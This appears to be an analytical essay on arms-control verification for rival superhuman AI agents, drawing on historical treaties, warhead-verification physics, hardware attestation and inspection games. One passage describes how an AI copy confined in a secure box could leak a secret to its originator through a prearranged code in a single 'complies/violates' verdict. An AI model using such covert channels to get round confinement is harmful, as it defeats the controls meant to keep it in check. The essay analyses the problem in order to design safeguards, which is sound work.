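Sharper senses help most when an agent can use them from a distance. In the model, they raise τ without B having to open up, so more agreements can work the way the battleship limits did. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* adds that small satellites should make agreements more likely for this reason, and may also make inspections easier to accept. If everyone can already see where a base is, B doesn't reveal its location by listing it as an inspection site.

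When monitoring does need access, the host wants what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, the ability to limit what the inspector collects and to check that the limit held. A fixed camera gives the host much of this control. A human inspector gives less, because the host can choose the route and confiscate the notes but can't find out what the inspector remembers. Vaynman judged in 2021 that AI would give very little, and that on balance it would make agreements less likely. Some of her reasons concerned the unreliability of AI systems at the time, which tended to misread a street sign with stickers on it, for example. Those reasons have little bearing on superhuman agents. Her main reason, that the host can't tell what the other side's analysis will get out of the data, applies to them more strongly. The other side won't explain its methods, because those are secret too.

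Something like this happened under the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The treaty gave hosts about as much control over collection as they could ask for. Members could examine each other's aircraft and sensors in advance, and the observing state had to give the host a copy of its pictures. In 2016 Russia asked to switch from film to digital sensors. According to Brookings' *The case for open skies*, officials at the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the treaty allowed the new sensors and that they added no new capabilities. But the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that digital techniques gave Russia a significant advantage. The Washington Free Beacon reported that Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded American nuclear forces, wrote that the vulnerability was "increasingly difficult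 to characterize". According to the Federation of American Scientists, a general and an admiral gave Congress opposite answers when asked whether the flights endangered those forces.

The United States announced in 2020 that it would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty. The Department of Defense's *DOD Statement on Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* mentions that Russia might use the treaty for military targeting, but according to the Arms Control Association, the main US complaint was that Russia had restricted flights over places such as Kaliningrad. The worry about digital pictures was therefore at most a contributing reason. Yet American officials could not agree on what Russia could learn from the pictures, even though they had copies.

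A superhuman host would catch many of the accidental disclosures that human hosts miss, because it could study the data as its rival would before handing them over, and remove whatever a mind like its own could exploit. It could still miss clues that are useful only when combined with something else the rival knows, because the host may not know that the rival knows it.

The host also can't test the data against methods that don't exist yet. Daley argues that a monitored party must consider what an adversary may later infer from stored data with better systems. Suppose that in the example the first year's visits raise A's conflict value to 14.3, below the limit of 14.55. Five years later, A reanalyses the same records with better methods and its conflict value rises to 14.7. The deal is no longer safe for B, even though A has made no more visits.

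In Coe and Vaynman's model, B can close itself again, after which the value of a conflict returns to what it was before B opened. That may be roughly right if A's advantage comes from knowing where B's forces are this week. It is wrong if A has learned about a permanent flaw in their design, because A keeps that knowledge after B expels the inspectors. B would therefore have to judge the risk before the first visit, including the risk from discoveries that neither side has made yet.

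### When better monitoring helps and when it hurts

Daley thinks that these problems make one another worse. His example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size and let each other monitor them. Monitors would check records of how the chips were used. But those records could also show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computers are, particularly when combined with data on electricity use, hiring and supply chains. Each country fears this and restricts what it hands over. The other country is then less sure that the first is complying and asks for more. Better analysis also makes every additional record more dangerous to release, so a stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

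In Daley's account, a treaty's domestic opponents also sustain the loop by presenting every remaining doubt as a reason to demand more access. AI agents might have no such opponents, which might weaken their loop, but the rest of it doesn't depend on politics or mistakes. Daley doesn't measure the loop's strength, and the agreement he describes is untried, so his account is better read as identifying a danger than as predicting a failure.

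Coe and Vaynman's model helps show that the danger depends on how much military advantage the inspector gains for each increase in its ability to detect violations. A better inspector learns more from each visit, both about compliance and about everything else. If it learned twice as much about both, it could make half as many visits and leave the host no worse off.

In the following cases, which also use invented numbers, B would gain 5 by arming, A needs a detection chance of about 0.45, and openness may raise A's conflict value to at most 14.55.

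| Monitoring | Detection from outside | Detection added per visit | Conflict value added per visit | Visits needed | A's conflict value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human inspectors | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 10 | 14.30 |
| Superhuman inspectors | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 5 | 14.75 |
| Superhuman inspectors and better outside sensors | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 2 | 14.30 |

The superhuman inspectors in the second row need only half as many visits as the human ones, but they learn so much beyond what they came to check that B would refuse to let them in. In the third row, A's outside sensors provide most of the evidence, and a deal is possible again.

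Better monitoring should help on balance when the items an agreement limits are large, slow to build and easy to recognise from outside, or when inspectors can reach them without passing anything sensitive. It should hurt when the items are small or easily disguised and are also kept close to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on making that material into weapons. Production takes place at a few big plants, but weapons work could go on at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to see much more to be equally confident of compliance.

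Agents could choose what to limit with this in mind. They might cap the output of chip factories, for example, without restricting what each chip is used for. Before signing, they could also move missiles and robots well away from the computers the agents run on. States can do this too, but their bases and factories are often too old and expensive to move.

The computers that the agents run on would be the hardest thing to open to inspection. A government that lets inspectors into a missile plant risks revealing that plant's secrets, but an agent that lets a rival examine its hardware may reveal how it makes decisions, what it will concede in a negotiation, or a software flaw that would disable every copy of it at once. One such discovery could be more useful in a conflict than all the missiles under discussion. If the agents want to limit research or software, the evidence of a violation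 would also be on those computers.

Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a third party that reports only whether the host is complying. This would avoid the trade-off if both sides trusted the third party, but the inspections in Iraq showed that a rival can infiltrate it. Daley would build the restriction into the monitoring equipment, which would separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the host check what was collected and kept. He says it is conjecture whether this can work for large AI computing clusters against a hostile state.

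## Can compliance be proved without giving away secrets?

Weapons laboratories have already worked on a smaller version of this problem, confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how it works. An inspector who watches a state dismantle 100 warheads wants to know that they were real, but the state keeps secret how much plutonium or uranium each one contains, and in which isotopes (forms of an element with different masses). According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), nuclear states fear that sharing such facts could weaken their deterrent, and many people argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it.

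### Devices that show only pass or fail

One approach is an information barrier, an automated device that takes the sensitive measurements, analyses them internally and shows only whether the object is valid. It can test this by comparing the object with a template, a record of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), any such check must catch deliberate fakes, confirm genuine warheads and avoid collecting secrets.

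But both sides must trust the device. If the host builds it, a hidden circuit might make it pass anything the host presents. If the inspector builds it, it might secretly store the measurements. Building it together helps only if each side can be sure the other hasn't altered a component. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports that a trusted information barrier has proved difficult to build for these reasons. Superhuman agents would be better at both finding and hiding such a circuit, and it isn't obvious which ability would be greater.

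### A picture that comes out blank

In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret. They borrowed an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone a claim is true without giving them any other information.

The method compares warheads by shining a beam of neutrons through them. A row of detectors sits behind the warhead, each filled with tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubble counts would form a crude picture of the warhead's interior. To prevent this, the host "preloads" the detectors before the inspection, while the inspector is out of the room. The host exposes each detector to just enough neutrons to make up the difference between the warhead's picture and a blank one.

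This example uses invented counts for three detectors. The two sides have agreed that a blank picture means 1,200 bubbles in every detector. The fake is a copy of the genuine warhead with two parts swapped.

| Detector | Bubbles added by a genuine warhead | Preload | Total for a genuine warhead | Bubbles added by the fake | Total for the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | 500 | 1,200 |
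| 2 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 650 | 1,050 |
| 3 | 650 | 550 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,350 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees about 1,200 bubbles in every detector, the same count they would see with no preload and no warhead. They could have predicted this count before the inspection, so they learn nothing about the design from it. With the fake, the counts in two detectors are off by 150. Random scatter at this count is about 35 (the square root of 1,200), so the inspector can be confident that the difference is real.

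The scatter must not reveal anything either. If the host could set the first preload to exactly 700 every time, only the 500 bubbles from the warhead would vary, and the scatter would be about 22 instead of 35. An inspector who measured enough warheads could then calculate the 500 from the scatter. Because the host makes the preloads with neutrons too, both parts vary at random, and the scatter of the total depends only on the total.

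A cheating host could prepare preloads that match its fakes. To stop this, the inspector randomly decides which set of detectors goes with which object. Suppose the host presents one genuine reference warhead and nine fakes, with one set of preloads made for the genuine warhead and nine for the fakes. The genuine set has a one in ten chance of being assigned to the reference. Any other assignment creates a mismatch. If the test misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the host's overall chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Philippe and colleagues suggest that this may already be low enough to deter cheating. A second independent round would cut the chance to about 4%, and a third to under 1%.

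The protection works only if the host follows the procedure. When an object doesn't match, the picture is no longer blank, and what appears may reveal something about the real design. This gives hosts another reason not to cheat, but a host that makes an honest mistake with its preloads also risks revealing something.

### What the laboratory tests found

Philippe and colleagues tested the method with seven detectors and an agreed total of 1,191 bubbles on 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel hidden under an aluminium hood. They tried one object identical to the reference and four fakes. The identical object gave a flat picture with the expected scatter. The test clearly detected three of the fakes, one with its cubes swapped left to right and two with a steel cube added or removed.

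The fourth fake had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. It differed from the reference by an amount that would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. A test strict enough to detect this fake would also fail about 13 of every 1,000 genuine warheads. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small.

The detectors contain no electronics, so there is much less to tamper with than in an information barrier. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* describes a further safeguard. The inspector makes detectors that scatter laser light in a complicated pattern and keeps a private record of it, which later shows whether the host has swapped one. The host can X-ray the detectors and take some apart at random, so neither side has to rely on the other's word about the equipment.

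The cube experiment used fast neutrons, which interact with different isotopes in similar ways. A host might therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium (more than 90% plutonium-239) with the more widely available reactor-grade kind (about 60%) undetected. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. The host places a filter of secret composition in the beam, and the inspector compares the reference and the candidate through the same filter.

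The experiment used molybdenum and tungsten in place of the plutonium isotopes and measured each object for about five minutes. The test rejected two objects that had the wrong mixture of metals. A box that looked the same as the genuine cylinder from the front passed at first, but failed when rotated by 45 or 90 degrees. With a real warhead, the host would first have to remove the plutonium core, because the surrounding explosive blocks most of the slow neutrons.

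This method is better at catching fakes but leaves the inspector with more data. The spectrum depends on both the warhead and the filter, and the host changes the filter for each angle so that the inspector always has more unknowns than measurements. But *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* warns that spectral data are so rich that proving they contain nothing sensitive is difficult. A host facing a superhuman inspector would have good reason to prefer the blank picture, which is as safe from clever analysis as an ideal one-time code.

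### Where the first genuine warhead comes from

Both methods show only that objects match. If the reference and the other nine objects are identical fakes, they all pass.

Engel and Danagoulian describe how inspectors might obtain a genuine reference. The inspectors visit a missile base without warning, choose a deployed warhead at random, and travel with it to the test site under seals that both sides check. The warhead's presence on a missile is evidence that it is real, because a state that depends on its missiles for deterrence would not want many of them to carry dummies.

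This seems sound for a nuclear state, though it is an inference about motives. If the state had put dummies on a tenth of its missiles, the inspector would have a 10% chance of choosing one as the reference. Choosing three references would cut the chance that all of them were dummies to about 0.1%, and if only some were dummies, the mismatch between them would expose the fraud. The inference would be weaker for an agent that kept some missiles mainly for display and relied on other weapons for its defence, because it could fill most of its missiles with dummies and still defend itself.

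### Proving what a computer did

For computers, the counterpart of the warhead test is hardware attestation, in which a chip produces evidence of how its owner used it without revealing the work itself. In a typical design, the chip stores a secret key. When the chip loads a program, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the program changes, and signs the hash with its key. An inspector who checks the signature learns that the chip loaded an approved program, but not what data it processed.

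This again depends on a device that both sides trust. A hidden flaw in it could let the owner forge signatures or the inspector read the data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that rivals would find it hard to trust these chips. For the near term, it suggests cruder measures, such as limiting how much information can leave a shared data centre and employing on-site staff who have little outside contact.

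*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does not rely on a trusted chip. Taps on every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre would record hashes of everything that passes. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand the data behind it. The owner could not substitute innocent data, because its hash would be different. The auditor would check the data in a separate facility designed to keep it private.

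If 1% of a data centre's work broke the rules, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including some of it. But the taps record only what crosses the boundary, so inspectors would also need to know that the chips had no spare time for work whose results stayed inside. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar design that relies on physical monitoring and repeated computations as well as taps.

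Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle make the separate facility unnecessary, because the owner would prove mathematically that it had followed the agreed procedure. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose such a proof for training the most advanced models. They think it must add no more than a single-digit percentage to the cost of training. The system overview more cautiously proposes switching to them "if and when they become viable".

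Some claims also depend on facts outside the computer. For example, someone has to test an AI-designed drug in a laboratory to confirm that it has the claimed properties. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes known limits on how quickly anyone can check computations that depend on such measurements, even when privacy doesn't matter. An agent might be able to prove that it trained a model with a certain amount of computation, but proving that the model can't design a pathogen would be much harder.

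Unlike the blank picture, most cryptographic proofs are secure only if some mathematical problem is too hard for the other side to solve. People can reasonably assume that other people can't solve these problems, but an agent would have less reason to assume this about a rival better at mathematics than any human. Methods whose secrecy doesn't depend on the rival's ability would therefore be more valuable to agents than to states, even if they required more resources.

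### How soon people could build it

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the most detailed estimate. They judged whether states could verify various kinds of agreement under four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that training methods may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work.

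| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge or AI chips | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

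To regulate data centres, states would install simple hardware made only for verification and build a "mutually verified" data centre that both sides had checked and that could process secrets from both. Harack and colleagues argue that this needs serious investment but no speculative advances. They are less hopeful about weapons and other mobile devices that run AI, because of technical limits and the owners' reluctance to allow inspection.

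That is a lot of verification for five years' work, and the pessimistic assumptions make it more credible. But those assumptions don't include a party that finds flaws in hardware far better than any human can. Rival agents might therefore need simpler equipment than states do, with fewer places to hide a flaw.

Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. This suggests designers can test how much a check reveals instead of asserting that it reveals little. However, six separate tasks are much less than a whole monitoring system. Daley also wants designers to test for leaks when a rival asks many questions and combines the answers with other data.

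### Revealing a secret only to a party that can't exploit it

The methods described so far try to keep the secret from the inspector. An agent could instead use conditional disclosure, revealing the secret only to a rival that has bound itself not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study this approach in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*.

They adapt an example in which two countries, A and B, dispute a territory. A doesn't know whether B's army is strong or weak. B also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors sent to assess its army would learn which one.

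As an example with invented numbers, suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. A strong B would win 70% of the time, so war is worth 60 to B and 20 to A. A weak B would win 30% of the time, so war is worth 20 to B and 60 to A. A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is strong. If A offers B 60, B always accepts, and A gets 40. If A offers only 20, a weak B accepts but a strong B fights, so A can expect 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. A therefore makes the low offer, and if B is strong, they fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

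A strong B would like to prove its strength, but inspectors who confirmed it would also find B's weak point. Suppose that if A launches a sneak attack on the weak point, A gains 10 and B loses 25, while if A attacks anywhere else, A loses 15. With an even chance of guessing right, A would lose 2.5 on average, so it won't attack blindly. But A will attack once inspectors have found the weak point. Even if A gave B 70 of the territory, B would have only 45 after the attack, which is less than the 60 it expects from war, so B keeps the inspectors out.

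Now suppose each side can hand its decisions to a device that checks the other's device first. B's device reveals everything, but only if A's device rules out a sneak attack and offers B 70 if B turns out to be strong or 20 if B turns out to be weak. A now expects 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80 = 70, up from 68. A strong B gets 70 instead of 60, a weak B does as well as before, and there is no war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this. With such devices, the parties can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure if the others punished it. These outcomes include all the efficient ones, in which no party could do better without another doing worse. If a party submits a different device, the others share their secrets among themselves and then punish it. They keep their secrets from that party because knowing them might help it avoid some of the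 punishment.

The devices could get stuck in a loop, each waiting for the other to disclose first. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with programs that occasionally cooperate without checking. A shared random signal ensures that they all skip the check at the same time. A cheater can exploit this slightly. If the programs skip the check with probability 1% and no party's payoff can exceed 100, cheating gains at most about 2 on average.

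The theorem is encouraging, but it relies heavily on the assumptions that disclosures are true and that the devices really control what the parties do. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor present AI systems are transparent enough or able to commit strongly enough, and they offer the result as an ideal. The parties would also need compatible devices and an agreed outcome. In the example, B could have demanded 75 instead of 70, and conditional disclosure doesn't determine which it gets.

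### Copies that return only a verdict

An agent that lets a rival read its program to check its commitments may also reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. Inside, the copies could read one another's full code but could not act on the outside world. They would report only the decisions that the agents' commitments produced. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

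The same arrangement could work for inspections. A's copy could use all of A's skill to examine B's computers and records inside the box, then report only whether B complied. The box would then delete the copy and everything it had learned. Because engineers can build inspection software to forget (Harack, 2026, *AI Verification*), this would solve one problem with human inspectors, whose memories the host can't check or erase.

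The box is an information barrier with a much more capable instrument inside, so both agents would have to trust it. B would also have to show that the records and code it put in the box were the ones it actually used.

Even the verdict could leak a secret, because A and its copy think alike and can agree on a code beforehand. In the example above, B's weak point is in one of two places, so A's copy could tell A where to attack by reporting "complies" for one place and "violates" for the other. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, makes the general point that when sender and receiver can coordinate, a channel that carries almost no information may still enable great harm.

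B could reduce this risk by putting its own copy in the box and requiring both copies to agree on the verdict. But B's copy could then block an honest finding that B had cheated. The agents could instead fix the tests in advance, so that A's copy had no choice about what to report. Then a compliant B would always get the same verdict, which would reveal as little as the blank picture does. But A's copy could no longer investigate anything unexpected, and that ability is much of the reason for sending a superhuman inspector.

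### How much of the trade-off is left

In Coe and Vaynman's model, these methods let A detect more cheating without gaining much advantage in a conflict. If an inspection revealed nothing but compliance, some deal would always be possible. The warhead test reveals almost nothing beyond the one fact it checks. An agent that restricted its agreements to facts that can be checked this way could probably accept far more inspections than states have.

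The methods also make refusals more informative. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* imagines a machine, audited by both sides, that reveals only whether a claim is true, and asks what legitimate reason a party would have for refusing it. A party could still honestly doubt the machine, but Saddam Hussein could not have cited his own safety as a reason to refuse a test that revealed nothing about how he protected himself.

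A proof limits only what the inspector learns from the proof itself. Even if the image of a warhead is blank, the inspector still knows which base it came from, how long the host took to deliver it, and how many others the host presented that month. Daley notes that safeguards on cooperative monitoring can't restrict what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. The host could hide some clues of this kind by moving warheads on a fixed schedule, or by running its computers at a constant load even when they had no work, though both would cost money.

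The proofs also don't show whether the host has declared every site. Better proofs could make a hidden site more valuable, since it would be the only place left to cheat.

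## Would certain detection stop cheating?

A party that discovers a hidden site still has to decide what to do about it. In a January 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained that the debate over arms control dwelt on how to detect violations and neglected what would happen next. He argued that even a high chance of detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction (Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). Iklé had already written in a memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), that the risk of detection deters only those who fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains.

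Superhuman agents would probably improve on governments most at detection, so they would run into Iklé's question sooner.

### A radar too big to hide

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk is the closest thing to a historical test of certain detection, even though American intelligence was slow to find it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help run a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. Such radars took five to seven years to build, so each side expected plenty of warning. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings was 270 feet tall.

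*Securing Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports former Soviet officials' explanation for building the radar at Krasnoyarsk. The government had considered a lawful site at Norilsk, but building on permafrost there would have been difficult and expensive. It knew that the Krasnoyarsk site broke the treaty and expected the Americans to find the radar soon, but thought they would treat it as a minor technical violation. These officials had reason to make the breach look innocent, and some in the US Defense Department believed the Soviets had chosen the site for missile defence. On either account, Soviet leaders could hardly have hoped to hide the radar, so they presumably thought they could tolerate its discovery.

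After the United States found the radar in July 1983, the Soviet Union claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. Few people believed this, partly because the radar pointed at the horizon instead of upward. The Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded in an internal note of December 1986 that the radar contradicted the treaty. The Soviet Union still spent years trying to get something in return for giving it up. It offered to stop work if the United States stopped modernising its radars in Greenland and Britain, and later to remove the equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty. In September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar unconditionally. A month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times'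 *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

Detection helped to reverse this breach, though it did not prevent it, and the radar never went into operation. Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to the United States, which refused year after year to accept anything short of dismantling, and less to Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival in power. But Gorbachev's arrival could easily have mattered more. The United States threatened very little. It aimed no military response specifically at the radar. In March 1987 President Reagan called past compliance "an essential prerequisite" for new agreements, but he signed one that December with the radar still standing. Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending. Roberts observed in 2001 that there were few examples of anyone restoring compliance without a change of regime.

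### Two lawful tests and a banned missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan signed that December, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It allowed a party to test a missile at those ranges from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia exploited this exception. Russia first flew a cruise missile called the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could pass as lawful by itself. To show a violation, the United States had to show that both tests used the same missile and that Russia meant to base it on land.

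That is much harder to demonstrate to outsiders than the position of a 270-foot building. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in 2014, but the Congressional Research Service (2014) noted that the finding included no details of the missile and no evidence. According to Coats, Russia denied everything, made counter-accusations, and asked for more information to learn how the United States had detected the missile. Russia did not admit that the missile existed until Washington published its name in late 2017, and then said that its range was within the limit. By late 2018, Russia had fielded several battalions of these missiles.

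Detection gave the United States time to prepare. Reif's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* quotes a senior defence official promising in 2015 that Russia would not gain "a significant military advantage" from the breach. But detection did not stop the programme or produce an admission before the United States left the treaty. Coats believed Russia wanted to keep the United States bound by the limits while Russia quietly built the missiles. His account comes from the accusing side, and Russia has never accepted it.

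### How much detection does deterrence need?

Suppose a party gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 40 if its rival detects and punishes it. If *q* is the chance of detection, its expected gain from cheating is 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q*. This falls below zero once *q* exceeds 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2, so a monitor could miss almost four breaches in five and still deter cheating.

This assumes that punishment always follows detection. Let *r* be the chance that it does, and suppose that a cheat who escapes punishment keeps the 10. Deterrence then requires *q* × *r* to exceed 0.2. If detection is certain, cheating can be deterred even when punishment is doubtful, since *r* needs to be only a little above 0.2. But if the cheat believes *r* is 0.1, it can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 from cheating, even though its rival will certainly find out. If the former Soviet officials were right about their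 government's reasoning, it built the radar for roughly this reason.

A cheat may reasonably expect to go unpunished, because punishment also harms the punisher. Iklé wrote that those who want to deter violations must be visibly ready to make a "double sacrifice", by spending more on defence and by risking a fiercer arms race. Suppose a breach gains the cheat 10 points and loses the victim 8, and punishing the cheat would restore those 8 points but lose the victim another 15. Punishment would leave the victim 7 points worse off than doing nothing, so its threat to punish is not credible. A cheat who realises this will break the agreement and gain the 10 points, however good the monitoring is.

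Better reasoning doesn't help here and may hurt, because governments sometimes punish out of anger or pride, which makes their threats more believable than calculation would. Superhuman agents might lack that advantage unless they could bind themselves to punish. They would still have reason to punish if letting one breach pass would invite another. For example, a victim that loses 8 from the first breach and expects to lose another 8 from a second is 1 better off if it accepts a loss of 15 to undo the first and prevent the second.

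The victim can also respond by restoring the balance, for example by building the weapons it would have built without a treaty. This threat is more believable, because the victim often wants those weapons anyway once it knows about the breach. Iklé thought it was a weak deterrent, because a cheater who was caught would be no worse off than before the treaty, and one who wasn't caught would gain an advantage.

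Near-certain detection makes restoration a much better deterrent. Suppose the secret programme costs the cheat 1, and the victim cancels the whole gain of 10 whenever it detects a breach. The cheat's expected net gain is then 10(1 − *q*) − 1, which is negative once the chance of detection, *q*, exceeds 0.9. Agents that almost never missed a breach could therefore deter one another just by taking back the advantage, provided they could respond before the cheat benefited. In Coe and Vaynman's similar model, a cheat who is caught loses only the benefits of the deal.

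Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the usual response to a violation is to break or leave the agreement. That also hurts everyone who still benefits from it. Egel and Vaynman prefer agreements with smaller penalties built in, such as the Iran nuclear deal, which let the other parties reimpose sanctions without leaving. Better detection makes small penalties more useful. If detection always cancels the gain of 10 and the monitor catches 95% of violations, a further penalty of only about 0.53 is enough to deter cheating, because 0.05 × 10 ≈ 0.95 × 0.53. The victim may be willing to impose a penalty that small even if it would never impose one of 40.

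Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that no treaty can reconcile Russia and China with the United States, because they want to overturn the order it wants to preserve. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. Opposed goals can make cheating more tempting. If the gain from undetected cheating were 200 instead of 10, and the penalty were still 40, the required detection chance would rise from 0.2 to about 0.83. That condition is stricter but could still be met. Egel and Vaynman note that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated both the INF Treaty and START I while Soviet violations of earlier agreements were unresolved.

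### Why a perfect inspector would still meet some cheating

So far, *q* has been fixed, but an inspector can choose how often to look, and a cheat can try to predict that choice. Game theorists have studied such problems since the 1960s, starting with arms control, according to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping an obligation that it may have an interest in breaking.

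In this simple version with invented numbers, the inspector loses 1 by inspecting and 50 by missing a breach. An inspection always catches a breach. The host's gains and losses are the same as before.

| | Host complies | Host cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector looks | Inspector −1, host 0 | Inspector −1, host −40 |
| Inspector doesn't look | Inspector 0, host 0 | Inspector −50, host +10 |

If the inspector always looked, the host would always comply. The inspector could then avoid a loss of 1 by not looking, but if it never looked, the host would cheat. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, both sides act at random. The host cheats just often enough that the inspector's expected loss is the same whether or not it looks. That loss is 1 if it looks and 50 times the chance of cheating if it doesn't, so the chance of cheating is 1/50, or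 2%. The inspector looks 20% of the time, which is the detection chance from the deterrence condition.

So some cheating remains even though inspections never fail. A harsher punishment doesn't reduce it. If the host's loss rose from 40 to 90, the inspector would look only 10% of the time, but the host would still cheat 2% of the time, because that figure depends on the inspector's costs, not on the host's loss. If inspections caught only half of all breaches, however, the chance of cheating would double to 4%.

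A perfect inspector can improve only by making inspections cheaper. If an inspection cost 0.01 instead of 1, the chance of cheating in each round would be 0.02%, and the chance of at least one breach over 50 independent rounds would fall from 64% to about 1%. Superhuman agents might come close to this cost, since copies of an agent could do the inspectors' work for little more than the price of running them. But cheap copies would not make it safer for an agent to open its own sites to inspectors in return, so cheating would fall most where agents could inspect from outside.

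An inspector could also be bound in advance to inspect at random 21% of the time, rather than deciding each time. The host could then expect 0.79 × 10 − 0.21 × 40 = −0.5 from cheating, so it would never cheat. The inspector would lose only 0.21 per round on average, compared with 1 in the equilibrium. A permanent inspectorate with its own budget and schedule, such as the IAEA, comes closer to this kind of commitment than a government that decides on each visit separately.

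### Evidence that gives away its source

A victim that needs help to punish a cheat must persuade others that a breach took place. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) describes how states often want to reveal what they know about violations but fear exposing how they learned it. In the INF Treaty dispute, for example, the United States gave Russia the names of the companies that made the disputed missile and its launcher, and the coordinates of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Each further detail would have strengthened the American case but might also have helped Russia find and close the source.

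Withholding evidence does harm too. *Verification*, a Cold War book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argued that excessive secrecy had left the public to judge compliance from leaks and guesswork. Roberts writes that many American allies stopped trusting US evidence after the Reagan administration failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

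Superhuman agents could find it harder than governments do to prove cheating without revealing how they detected it. Suppose agent A could have learned about B's secret missile from a satellite, a listening post, an informant or a flaw in B's software. If A publishes a fuel reading that only the software flaw could have supplied, B will repair the flaw. If A publishes only the missile's length, B can't tell which source A used, but other agents have less reason to believe the accusation. A superhuman B could also work out the source from much smaller clues than a person would need. And if any of these agents could forge a convincing recording, the others would want to know where A's evidence came from, which A wants to hide.

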